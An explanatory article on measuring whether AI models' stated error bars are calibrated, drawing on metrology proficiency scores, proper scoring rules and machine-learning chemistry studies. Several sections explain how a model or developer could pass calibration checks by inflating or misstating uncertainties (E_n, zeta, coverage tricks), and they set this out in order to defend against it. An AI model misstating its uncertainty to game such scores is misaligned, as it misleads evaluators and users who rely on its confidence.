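# Scoring the calibration of AI models' numerical estimates with stated uncertainties

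## Values, error bars and what it means for them to be calibrated

An AI model that answers a question with a number can also state how far off that number may be, with an error bar, a range or a probability distribution. The model is calibrated if errors of the stated size occur about as often as its statements imply. Checks for this long predate AI. Meteorologists use them to grade weather forecasts, and particle physicists use them to test their analyses. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), a review of how physicists can validate machine-learning results, explains that AI systems need the same checks because decisions in uses such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving depend on the model's confidence in a number as well as on the number itself.

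### One estimate and its normalised error

Suppose a chemist asks a model for the melting point of a compound, and the model answers 152 °C with a standard uncertainty of 4 °C. A careful laboratory measurement gives 146 °C. The model's estimate, 152 °C, is the reported value. The chemist compares it with the laboratory's 146 °C, which is the reference value. A reference value may be a known true value or a better measurement.

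The error is the reported value minus the reference value, 6 °C in this case. Dividing it by the stated uncertainty gives the normalised error, z:

z = (reported value − reference value) / σ = (152 − 146) / 4 = 1.5

So the model missed by one and a half times its own error bar, and the positive sign means it guessed too high. Particle physicists call z a pull. Because the units cancel, an evaluator can pool z values for melting points, masses and prices.

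*Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's international guide to stating measurement uncertainty, warns that error and uncertainty are not synonyms. An answer's error can't be calculated without a reference value, but its uncertainty is stated before anyone has checked the answer. A large uncertainty can be appropriate even for a lucky guess with zero error.

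### Ways to state an uncertainty

In the late 1970s, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent a questionnaire on measurement uncertainty to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure for stating it, but they did not agree on which. The JCGM guide grew out of that survey. Its basic quantity is the standard uncertainty, σ, which is the stated size of a typical error, expressed as one standard deviation. Multiplying σ by a coverage factor k, typically between 2 and 3, gives the expanded uncertainty, U. With k = 2, the melting point has U = 8 °C and a range from 144 to 160 °C.

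A model can also state an interval, which gives two end points and the probability that the true value lies between them, or a full distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) treats the distribution as the most complete of these forms, since the estimate, the standard uncertainty and the interval can all be derived from it. Deriving the distribution from the other forms requires an assumption about its shape.

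The distribution is usually assumed to be normal (a bell curve), with about 68% of its probability within one σ of the centre, 95% within 1.96σ and 99.7% within 3σ. The model's 95% interval for the melting point is therefore 152 ± 1.96 × 4, or 144.2 to 159.8 °C. The commonly used factor of 2 is 1.96 rounded. Conversely, σ is half the width of a 95% interval divided by 1.96, or half the width of a 90% interval divided by 1.645.

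Converting an interval to a standard deviation σ in this way is reliable only if the assumed normal distribution fits. A model that answers "about 100, with 95% probability between 10 and 1,000" has given a lopsided interval, which no single σ describes on the ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale the interval is symmetrical (2 ± 1 in powers of ten), and σ is 0.51. An evaluator computing z has to choose the scale before looking at the results.

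The plus-or-minus sign is ambiguous. JCGM advises against using it before a standard uncertainty, because readers traditionally take "±" to mark a range with a high level of confidence. Suppose the model had written only "152 ± 8 °C". If 8 is a standard uncertainty, z is 0.75. If it is an expanded uncertainty with k = 2, the standard uncertainty is 4 and z is 1.5, so z² is four times as large. When a prompt asks for "an error bar" without naming the kind, the evaluator has to guess which one the model meant, and the score depends on that guess.

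### Calibration over many estimates

Calibration is a property of a collection of estimates. One common way to check it is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the reference value. If the estimates are calibrated, about 95% of their 95% intervals should contain the reference value. Haußmann and colleagues call a method overconfident if coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if it is above.

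The other check is the average of the squared normalised errors, z². If the errors centre on zero and have the standard deviation σ that the model states, the average squared error is σ², so the mean squared z should be close to 1. The error bars are too large if the value is below 1 and too small if it is above 1. For example, if a model always states a standard deviation of 4 °C but its errors centre on zero with a standard deviation of 8 °C, its mean squared z will be about 4. If the errors are also normal, its "95%" intervals will contain the truth only about 67% of the time.

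Coverage and mean squared z can disagree, because coverage counts only hits and misses while mean squared z depends on the size of each miss. Suppose that 95 of 100 answers have a z of 0.5 and the other five have a z of 10. Coverage is exactly 95%, but the mean squared z is 5.2, almost all of it from the five answers with a z of 10.

Neither check is enough to detect bias, a tendency to err in one direction. If a model's melting points are 3 °C too high on average, scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 2.6 °C and have a stated σ of 4 °C, the mean squared z is still about 1, but the mean z is 0.75 instead of 0. Haußmann and colleagues therefore look at the whole distribution of pulls, which for normal errors should have a mean of 0 and a width of 1. They add that heavy tails or skew need not be a fault, since the quantity itself may not follow a normal distribution.

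In work on AI, "calibration" can also refer to the probabilities that models assign to their answers. A model may state an 80% probability that option B is right, for example, and evaluators then check whether answers given that probability are right 80% of the time. The error bars that evaluators put on benchmark scores are different from both kinds of model-stated uncertainty, because they describe the evaluator's uncertainty about the model's average performance.

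### Accuracy and sharpness

Accuracy is how close the reported values are to the reference values. A model whose melting points are typically off by 20 °C, and which states σ = 20 °C, is inaccurate but calibrated. A second model that is typically off by 2 °C and states σ = 0.5 °C is ten times more accurate but poorly calibrated. Its errors are typically four times its stated σ, so its mean squared z is 16. A chemist would want the second model's melting points but should not trust its error bars.

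Sharpness is the narrowness of the stated intervals or distributions. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on the forecasts and the outcomes together. The paper illustrates this with simulated weather forecasts, in which each day's outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean μ that varies randomly from day to day. One forecaster knows μ and states exactly that distribution. Another always states the long-run climate, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time, so both are calibrated in terms of coverage, but the informed forecaster's interval is 3.9 units wide and the climate forecaster's is 5.5. The paper recommends choosing the sharpest forecasts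 among those that are calibrated.

They also simulated an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third gets the centre right but states a standard deviation 30% too large. None of them ever states the correct distribution. Yet across all three students, the outcomes fall below each stated percentile almost exactly as often as they should, with a discrepancy of at most 0.0032. The pooled mean squared z is 1.03, so it would not reveal the errors either. An AI model could look just as well calibrated in a pooled score if it were too cautious on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and an evaluator would have to score the two groups separately to find out.

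### Why one estimate is not enough

The chemist's z of 1.5 is weak evidence about the model's calibration. If errors are normal, a calibrated model will miss by at least 1.5 times its stated σ about 13% of the time, and a model whose typical errors are twice as large as it states will do so about 45% of the time, so an error of this size is unremarkable in either case. A z of 10 would be good evidence that something was wrong with that particular answer, but it would not show how often such answers occur.

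Ten estimates give only weak evidence of whether a model is calibrated. Ten independent, normally distributed errors from a perfectly calibrated model can easily give a mean squared z anywhere between 0.3 and 2.0. With a hundred, the range narrows to roughly 0.7 to 1.3. Coverage is also unreliable with ten estimates. All ten of a calibrated model's 95% intervals will contain the true value 60% of the time, so ten out of ten does not show that the intervals are too wide.

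These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is often doubtful. If an agent measures one quantity fifty times with the same badly adjusted instrument, the fifty errors share a cause, so they provide much less evidence about the agent's calibration than fifty independent errors would.

### When the reference value is uncertain too

So far the laboratory's 146 °C has counted as exact. Suppose instead that it has a standard uncertainty of 3 °C. Some of the 6 °C difference may then be the laboratory's error, and the denominator has to allow for that. For two uncorrelated values, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, a rule that JCGM gives for sums and differences alike. The combined uncertainty is therefore

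√(4² + 3²) = 5 °C

and z falls from 1.5 to 1.2. In IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, an entry in the glossary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, two results are compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of this combined uncertainty. Laboratories build their E_n and zeta scores on the same denominator.

Leaving out the reference's uncertainty unfairly makes a calibrated model look overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model that states 4 °C would get a mean squared z of about 1.56 against references that are themselves uncertain by 3 °C. Including the reference's uncertainty corrects this, but poor references can then hide a poor error bar. A model that states 1 °C when its typical error is 4 °C has a mean squared z of 16 against exact references, but 1.1, which looks fine, against references with an uncertainty of 12 °C. Neither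 formula gives a strong test when the references are very uncertain.

Adding the variances also assumes that the model's estimate and the reference value are uncorrelated. If the model has partly copied the reference value, for example because the number was in its training data, the difference between the two will be smaller than the formula predicts, and the error bar will look too wide.

### What makes a score proper

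A model or its developer can satisfy both calibration checks without knowing anything. A model can get 95% coverage on twenty questions by stating an extremely wide interval for nineteen and an extremely narrow one for the last. The squared normalised error is even easier to exploit if an evaluator treats it as a penalty to minimise. If a model expects errors of about 4 °C, its expected penalty is 1 when it states σ = 4 °C but only 0.01 when it states σ = 40 °C.

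A proper score removes the incentive to misstate uncertainty, because its expected value is best when the model states the uncertainty it actually has. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game. John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

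The condition is short. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for stating the distribution P when the outcome turns out to be y. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty for stating P when the outcomes follow the distribution Q. The score is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. If Q is what the model expects, the condition means that no other statement has a lower expected penalty than an honest one. If Q is the distribution that really produces the outcomes, it means that over many outcomes no forecast can beat the true distribution on average.

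*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines scores so that higher is better, whereas most recent work treats them as penalties. Readers therefore have to check which convention is used before comparing two sets of results. The logarithmic score and the interval score are both proper.

A score that is proper but not strictly proper may not test a model's error bars. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) lists squared error as one such score. It depends only on the mean of the stated distribution, so a model can attach any error bar to the same mean and get the same result. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, including when data are unlimited.

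## Laboratory comparisons: the E_n and zeta scores

Laboratories check their results through proficiency testing, in which many of them measure the same material and an organiser scores the answers. Two of the scores, zeta and E_n, divide a laboratory's error by the combined uncertainty of its result and the reference value. A participant can improve either score by stating a larger uncertainty, a weakness that would matter just as much for an AI model.

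### How a proficiency test works

The organiser prepares a batch of material, checks that it is uniform and sends a portion to each laboratory. The laboratories measure it and report their results by a deadline. The organiser does not disclose the reference value, which testers call the assigned value, until the deadline has passed (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006, *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*).

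An organiser can obtain the assigned value by adding a known amount of a substance to a clean base material, or by having a group of expert laboratories measure the material carefully. But most organisers use a consensus of the participants' own results, usually a median or an average that gives outliers less weight. Consensus values are cheap and usually close to reliable reference values. However, if most participants share the same bias, the few unbiased laboratories get the bad scores, and with fewer than about 15 participants the consensus is too uncertain to be much use.

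The main purpose of the test is to alert laboratories to problems they did not know about. Laboratories also show their scores to customers and accreditation assessors, and Thompson and colleagues warn that this pressures analysts to excel in the test instead of checking their routine work.

### The four scores

ISO 13528 (ISO, 2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, gives formulas for four scores. In these formulas, x is the laboratory's reported value and x_pt is the assigned value. Their standard uncertainties are u(x) and u(x_pt), and their expanded uncertainties are U(x) and U(x_pt).

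The simplest is the z score:

z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

The denominator of the z score, σ_pt, is a tolerance that the organiser sets, ideally the amount of uncertainty that users of such measurements can accept. For lead in wine, for example, Thompson and colleagues suggest a σ_pt of 20% of the assigned value over a wide range of concentrations. The laboratory's stated uncertainty does not enter the z score, so despite its name, the score is different from the normalised error that physicists call a pull. Some organisers set σ_pt to the spread of the participants' results, but then about 95% of laboratories get an acceptable score in every round, however good or bad their measurements are.

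The z′ score (pronounced "z-prime") allows for an uncertain assigned value:

z′ = (x − x_pt) / √(σ_pt² + u(x_pt)²)

ISO treats the assigned value's uncertainty as negligible if it is below 0.3σ_pt, in which case z and z′ differ by at most about 4%. Thompson and colleagues advise against z′ because it hides that the assigned value is too uncertain. They would rather the organiser marked the z scores as provisional or, in bad cases, issued none.

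The zeta score replaces the organiser's tolerance with the uncertainty that the laboratory itself stated:

ζ = (x − x_pt) / √(u(x)² + u(x_pt)²)

The E_n score has the same form but uses expanded uncertainties:

E_n = (x − x_pt) / √(U(x)² + U(x_pt)²)

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories, gives the conventional thresholds. For z, z′ and zeta, an absolute value of up to 2 is acceptable, a value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a value of 3 or more is unacceptable. A result passes on E_n if the absolute value is below 1. (Other guidance also passes a value of exactly 1.)

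If both expanded uncertainties use a coverage factor of 2, E_n is half of zeta. A result with a zeta of 2.5 therefore gets only a warning, but its E_n is 1.25, which is a fail. ISO points out that if the coverage factors differ, the E_n denominator is no longer a proper combined uncertainty, so an evaluator should convert both values to standard uncertainties first. ISO also warns that a consensus value is correlated with the results used to calculate it, which makes scores slightly too small. For example, z′ is about 10% too small when the consensus value's uncertainty is 0.3σ_pt.

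### One measurement with two stated uncertainties

Suppose a laboratory reports 10.4 and the assigned value is 10.0, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. The organiser has set σ_pt at 0.4. The error is 0.4, so

ζ = 0.4 / √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 2.8

E_n = 0.4 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.4

The E_n score is a fail. Now suppose that the laboratory had reported the same 10.4 but stated a standard uncertainty of 0.3.

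| Score | Error divided by | Stating 0.1 | Stating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | the organiser's tolerance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| z′ | the tolerance and the assigned value's uncertainty | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| zeta | both standard uncertainties | 2.8 (warning) | 1.3 (acceptable) |
| E_n | both expanded uncertainties | 1.4 (fail) | 0.63 (pass) |

The measurement is no better, but the laboratory now passes. Any stated standard uncertainty above about 0.173 would have been enough.

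### Why inflated uncertainties pass

The example holds in general. Write d for the error and r for the standard uncertainty of the assigned value. If the laboratory states a standard uncertainty u, then

|ζ| = |d| / √(u² + r²)

Only the denominator depends on u, so a larger u gives a smaller |ζ| for any nonzero error. The expected |ζ| therefore also falls as u grows, whatever errors the laboratory expects to make. A laboratory can always lower its expected |ζ| by stating more uncertainty than it has, so |ζ| is not a proper score to minimise.

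With coverage factors of 2, a result fails on E_n if

|d| > 2√(u² + r²)

Raising u raises the limit on the right, so it can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. This score is not proper either, because an honest laboratory can do worse on average than a dishonest one. For example, suppose a laboratory's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the assigned value is also uncertain by 0.1. If the laboratory honestly states 0.1, it will fail about 4.6% of the time. If it states 0.3, it will fail about eight times in a million.

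The other uncertainties in the denominator have the same effect. Calibration laboratories often compare themselves by measuring the same travelling instrument, called a transfer standard. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, point out that instability in the transfer standard or in the participant's measurements increases the denominator and so makes it easier to pass. They found this problem in past comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure. In the example above, if the instrument drifted enough to add a further standard uncertainty of 0.2, the honest laboratory's E_n would fall from 1.4 to 0.82, and its error bar of 0.1 would pass without a proper test.

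Wright, Toman and colleagues had shown in *Transfer Standard Uncertainty Can Cause Inconclusive Inter-Laboratory Comparisons* that some comparisons cannot settle whether a laboratory's claim is right. Frahm and Wright therefore favour newer criteria that allow a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. When they applied these criteria to recent comparisons, most of the earlier verdicts stood, but some passes became inconclusive. An evaluator of AI models could also return "inconclusive" when the reference values are too uncertain to test the model's error bars, but a model could still pass with an inflated error bar when the reference value is good.

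### How metrologists deal with inflated uncertainties

One defence is to check whether the stated uncertainty is plausible before using it. ISO suggests a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the standard uncertainty of the assigned value, since a participant is unlikely to measure more precisely than the organiser's reference method. This limit applies when the assigned value does not come from the participants' results and has negligible uncertainty. The upper limit is 1.5 times the robust standard deviation of the participants' results, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect.

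The upper limit would catch the inflated uncertainty in the example only if the participants agreed closely. If the robust standard deviation of their results is 0.15, the limit is 0.225 and the stated 0.3 is suspicious. If it is 0.25, the limit is 0.375 and the stated 0.3 passes, even though the laboratory has tripled its error bar. ISO calls the limits "informative indicators only". They can flag a valid uncertainty or miss a wrong one, so a value outside them should lead to a check, not an automatic penalty.

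These limits come from the 2015 edition of the standard. The current edition, from August 2022, is a minor revision according to its foreword, which is in iTeh Standards' preview of *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison*. The foreword lists added notes and corrected formulas, none of them in the clause on participants' uncertainties.

An evaluator can apply the upper limit to AI models only if several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question. Even then, the spread of the answers is a poor guide if the models share a mistake.

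Another defence is to read zeta beside z. Because stated uncertainty does not enter z, a laboratory cannot repair a bad z score by inflating its error bar. ISO describes how to interpret the two together:

- If both scores repeatedly exceed 3, the laboratory's results are poor and its uncertainty estimate leaves out something important.
- If z is repeatedly 3 or more but zeta stays below 2, the laboratory may know its uncertainty well, but its measurements are not good enough for the scheme. This can happen when a laboratory uses a quick screening method and the others use a more exact one.

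In the example with a stated uncertainty of 0.1, z is 1.0 and zeta is 2.8. The result is accurate enough for the organiser's purpose, but the error is surprisingly large for the uncertainty the laboratory claimed.

An accurate laboratory that overstates its uncertainties is harder to detect, because both of its scores are low. A single zeta score near zero is a good result, but Thompson and colleagues note that scores that stay low over a long period may indicate an overestimated uncertainty. For the simulated laboratory that states an uncertainty of 0.3 when its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average |ζ| would be about 0.36, compared with 0.80 for a laboratory that states its uncertainty correctly. One round can't distinguish the two, but a few dozen could.

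In *How to combine proficiency test results with your own uncertainty estimate* (2000), the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee argues that test organisers could not attach any meaning to scores based on submitted uncertainties, because they have no control over whether those uncertainties are appropriate. The committee also advises against E_n, because it ignores how accurate the result needs to be and because including the assigned value's uncertainty can create a false sense of security. If that uncertainty is large enough to matter, the committee says, it is large enough to cast doubt on the whole test.

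Thompson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion six years later. They recommend that schemes should not normally issue zeta scores, partly because a zeta of −3.7 could come from a large error with a large uncertainty or from a small error with a small one. They leave it to laboratories to calculate zeta as a check on their own estimates.

The literature uses the names of these scores inconsistently, so anyone comparing published scores needs to check the denominators. The "zeta-score" in the committee's brief divides the error by the uncertainty a customer can accept, which makes it a customised z score. The brief's formula for E_n uses standard uncertainties and matches what ISO calls zeta.

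The committee's objection is strongest when a customer mainly needs an accurate number, as is common in chemical analysis. It is weaker in calibration, where, according to Frahm and Wright, comparisons mainly serve to show that the laboratories' stated uncertainties are correct. A test of an AI model's error bars has the same purpose, so it must use the stated uncertainties. But the evaluator also needs a separate measure of accuracy, which z provides, and a score that does not reward inflated uncertainties.

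### How often scientists' error bars are too small

An evaluator also needs to know how well human scientists do by the same standard. In theory, about 5% of normalised errors should be larger than 2, but the share in published measurements is far higher.

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental physical constants. They found that the reported uncertainties consistently underestimated the actual errors, and they compared this to the overconfidence that psychologists find when people assess uncertain quantities. This is partly because estimating a possible systematic error, one that affects every reading in the same way, always involves judgement.

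A post on the blog Overcoming Bias summarises their figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside their 98% intervals, compared with the expected 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. If the errors were normally distributed, a share of 7% would mean that typical errors were about 1.3 times as large as stated, 14% about 1.6 times, and 57% about four times.

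*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002, a reprint of the study) gives two examples. Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge turned out 15 years later to be wrong by 0.6%, or three of his standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In the second example, six measurements made before 1973 of a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well with each other, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found an experimental reason. The agreement among the early measurements was therefore poor evidence that their error bars were right.

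The largest study of this kind is *Not Normal* (2016), by the physicist David Bailey. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and interlaboratory comparisons. He included only quantities with at least five independent measurements and converted every uncertainty to the equivalent of one standard deviation. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, which gives the absolute zeta score of one measurement with the other as its reference. A pair with a score above 2 would fail an E_n test with coverage factors of 2.

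| Measurements | Differences above 2 | Above 3 | Above 5 | Range that holds 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Key comparisons (a subset, by national laboratories) | 23% | 13% | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
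| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Stable particles (a subset of particle physics) | 9.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| Normal distribution, correct uncertainties | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

The differences depart from a normal distribution mostly in the tails. In nuclear physics, 38% of differences are larger than one combined standard uncertainty, slightly above the 32% that a normal distribution predicts, but differences larger than five uncertainties are more than 50,000 times as common as predicted. Bailey found that a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, fits the data best. For several of the sets, the fitted tails are so heavy that the distribution has no finite variance, so an average of squared differences would not converge, however many measurements it included.

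The interlaboratory comparisons did worst, perhaps because participants did not know the expected value or each other's results. Researchers who publish a measurement of a known constant do have an expected value, and they are likely to look harder for mistakes if their result is far from it. Bailey found that physics measurements were more likely to agree if they were published close together in time, and he expects the tails would be heavier without this effect.

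Some of the causes were simple mistakes. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram, which Bailey judges to be an obvious error. Other causes were effects nobody had thought of. For the first five years of the LEP particle collider near Geneva, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson did not know that electric current leaking from a nearby railway was changing the accelerator's magnetic field. Their error bars could have covered this effect only by including an allowance for unknown errors.

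These rates are a better baseline for AI than the textbook 5%. If an AI agent repeats physics measurements and 16% of its pulls are larger than 2, it is about as reliable as published particle physics by this measure. The comparison is only approximate, because each of Bailey's differences tests two error bars, and a large difference does not show which of them was too small. The baseline also depends heavily on the field. For the six national laboratories with the most results in the key comparisons, Bailey found much lighter tails in measurements of physical standards such as length and mass. But their chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, had tails almost as heavy as those of the other participants.

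## Machine-learned chemistry predictions: averaging squared normalised errors

A machine-learning model in chemistry can make thousands of predictions, each with its own stated uncertainty, so an evaluator can average their squared normalised errors, whereas the organiser of a proficiency test scores a laboratory's few results one at a time. This average, the mean squared z, reveals inflated uncertainties that pass an E_n or zeta test. But it can equal 1, the value expected for calibrated uncertainties, even when the uncertainties are wrong for every kind of molecule, and a few extreme errors can dominate it.

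### Where the predictions and error bars come from

Calculating a molecule's energy from quantum mechanics is slow, so chemists train neural networks on energies they have already calculated and use the networks to predict the rest. An uncertainty on each prediction helps them decide when to go back to the slow calculation. Busk, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, built a system of this kind from five networks, which they trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network outputs an energy and a variance for every molecule. The system reports the average of the five energies, and its stated variance is

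σ² = average of the five variances + variance of the five energies

The average of the variances accounts for errors that more training data would not remove. The variance of the energies measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and they tend to differ more for molecules unlike those in the training data.

σ may not match the real errors, so Busk and colleagues compared the stated uncertainties with the errors on molecules that the networks had not trained on, and rescaled the uncertainties to fit. The rescaling did not change the predicted energies. They then tested the system on further molecules, about 250,000 in one of their two collections. They treated the results of the slow calculations as exact reference values, so z is the error divided by σ alone.

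### The target of 1

A calibrated model should have a mean squared z close to 1. Its errors do not have to be normally distributed for this to hold, but their variance has to be finite.

Multiplying every σ by a factor c divides the mean squared z by c². A laboratory that triples its uncertainty improves its E_n score, but a calibrated model that does so takes its mean squared z from 1 to 0.11, which is too low. The evaluator therefore has to score the distance from 1 in either direction. The square root of the mean squared z shows how far off the error bars are, so a value of 0.5 means they are about 1.4 times too wide.

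Since a calibrated model can still be inaccurate, the logarithmic score adds a penalty for large uncertainties to the mean squared z. A developer can bring the mean squared z to 1 by multiplying every σ by the square root of its current value, so the test is informative only on data not used for the rescaling.

The target for the average squared z is above 1 when a system estimates its error bar from a few repeats. Suppose an agent runs a calculation n times, reports the average and derives σ from the scatter. The scatter of a few values is sometimes much too small by chance, and dividing by it gives a very large z. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) gives the target for unbiased, normal errors as (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 for five repeats and 1.07 for thirty. An evaluator who expected 1 would wrongly call an agent with five repeats overconfident.

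### Biased errors and the variance of z

Some studies, including the one by Busk and colleagues, report the variance of z instead. The two are related by

variance of z = mean squared z − (mean z)²

so they agree if the errors average zero. Take the model from the first section whose melting points are 3 °C too high on average, with a scatter of 2.6 °C around that average. If it states σ = 4 °C, its mean squared z is about 1 but the variance of z is only 0.42, which suggests that the error bars are too wide. If it states σ = 2.6 °C, the variance of z is exactly 1 but the mean squared z is 2.3.

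The variance of z therefore tests whether σ describes the scatter, while the mean squared z tests whether σ covers the whole error, including bias. Someone who receives a single predicted melting point needs the error bar to cover the bias too, because they cannot remove it. Another reason Pernot prefers the mean squared z is that evaluators often split their data into groups, and the errors in a group can be biased even if the errors overall are not.

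In practice, the variance of z and the mean squared z may differ little. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024; ML-UQ stands for machine-learning uncertainty quantification) includes a data set of 5,000 predictions of logP, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in oil rather than water. The mean z is −0.26, a clear bias, but the variance of z is 0.90 and the mean squared z is 0.97.

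### A perfect average made of two wrong halves

Suppose a model states σ = 1 for every molecule. Half of the molecules are light, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are heavy, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.323. The mean squared z is

(0.5² + 1.323²) / 2 = (0.25 + 1.75) / 2 = 1

But the error bars are twice as wide as they should be for light molecules and about a quarter too narrow for heavy ones. Overall coverage barely reveals this. If the errors are normal, the 95% intervals contain the reference value for nearly all of the light molecules and 86% of the heavy ones, or 93% overall.

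Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, asked seven recent models to predict properties of 150 test molecules in each of four data sets, and to state a standard deviation for each prediction. The prompt explained that the measured value should fall within one standard deviation about 68% of the time. Most of the models had memorised part of ESOL, a data set of water solubilities. For 63 of its molecules, at least one model could reproduce the published value to three significant figures without seeing any examples, while for another 50, none could.

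On the 63 recalled molecules, the typical error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 0.42 times its stated σ. On the 50 others it was 1.27 times. Squaring these figures gives a mean squared z of about 0.18 and 1.6, and pooling all 113 molecules gives about 0.8. The stated uncertainties were far too wide for the recalled molecules and too narrow for the others, but an evaluator who saw only the pooled value would conclude that they were slightly too wide overall.

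Busch and colleagues set out to test whether a larger σ goes with a larger error, and calibration was a side result. On the three data sets that the models had not memorised, the rank correlation between σ and error was at most 0.46, about the same as for conventional chemistry models. A rank correlation stays the same if a model multiplies every σ by ten, so it does not show whether language models state the right σ for unfamiliar molecules.

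### Grouping the predictions

The remedy is to split the predictions into groups and calculate the mean squared z in each. In Pernot's terms, grouping by stated uncertainty tests consistency, meaning that small error bars are as trustworthy as large ones. Grouping by a property of the input, such as the molecule's mass, tests adaptivity, meaning that the error bars are right for every kind of molecule.

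A model can pass one test and fail the other. In the example with light and heavy molecules, every σ is 1, so grouping by stated uncertainty produces a single group with a mean squared z of 1, and the miscalibration shows up only when grouping by mass.

Pernot shows the difference on 13,885 molecular energies from the QM9 collection. An earlier system from Busk's group had predicted these energies with recalibrated uncertainties. Overall, the mean squared z was 0.96 and the mean z was close to zero. Pernot sorted the predictions into 100 equal groups and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each group's mean squared z. If the model were calibrated throughout, about 95 of the 100 intervals should contain 1.

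| Predictions grouped by | Share of intervals that contain 1 |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 60% |
| Share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | 62% |

Grouping the predictions by stated uncertainty showed only mild miscalibration. But for molecules lighter than about 120 daltons (roughly the mass of 120 hydrogen atoms), the mean squared z was around 0.5, so the error bars were about 1.4 times too wide.

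Busk and colleagues found a similar fault in their newer system when they sorted one collection by energy. The error bars were too narrow for low-energy molecules and too wide for high-energy ones. Their recalibration could not correct this because it adjusts each σ according to its size, regardless of the molecule.

Groups should also be based on a meaningful property. Pernot tried random groups and found that they are unlikely to isolate the faulty part of the data, and that when they do, they don't explain what is wrong with it. If the inputs are hard to sort, he suggests grouping by predicted value, although this may be correlated with the errors. For a language model, the ESOL result suggests grouping questions by whether the model has probably memorised the answer. Pernot advises having at least 100 predictions in each group.

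### The expected normalised calibration error

Many machine-learning studies condense the groups into one number, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which Dan Levi and colleagues proposed. The evaluator sorts the predictions by stated uncertainty, divides them into K groups and compares two quantities in each group. One is the root mean variance (RMV), the square root of the average σ². The other is the root mean squared error (RMSE). Then

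ENCE = (1/K) × sum over the groups of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Suppose three groups have RMVs of 1, 2 and 4 and RMSEs of 1.2, 2 and 3. The differences between RMV and RMSE, as fractions of the RMV, are 0.2, 0 and 0.25. The ENCE is their average, 0.15, so the RMSE differs from the RMV by 15% of the RMV on average.

Busk and colleagues computed the ENCE with 15 groups. Recalibration reduced it for energies from 0.265 to 0.060 in one dataset and from 0.334 to 0.091 in the other. For the forces on the atoms, it fell from 0.296 to 0.009 and from 0.450 to 0.065, respectively.

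Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ENCE above 0, because the RMSE of a finite group differs from its expected value by chance and the formula counts every deviation as positive. If the errors are normally distributed and each group holds n predictions, a calibrated model gets about 0.56/√n. That is 0.056 for groups of 100 but only about 0.004 for the groups of nearly 17,000 in the larger test by Busk and colleagues. Their ENCE of 0.060 for energies therefore indicates a small but real miscalibration, but with groups of 100 it would be close to a perfectly calibrated model's score. Pernot advises comparing ENCE values only between data sets with the same size and grouping.

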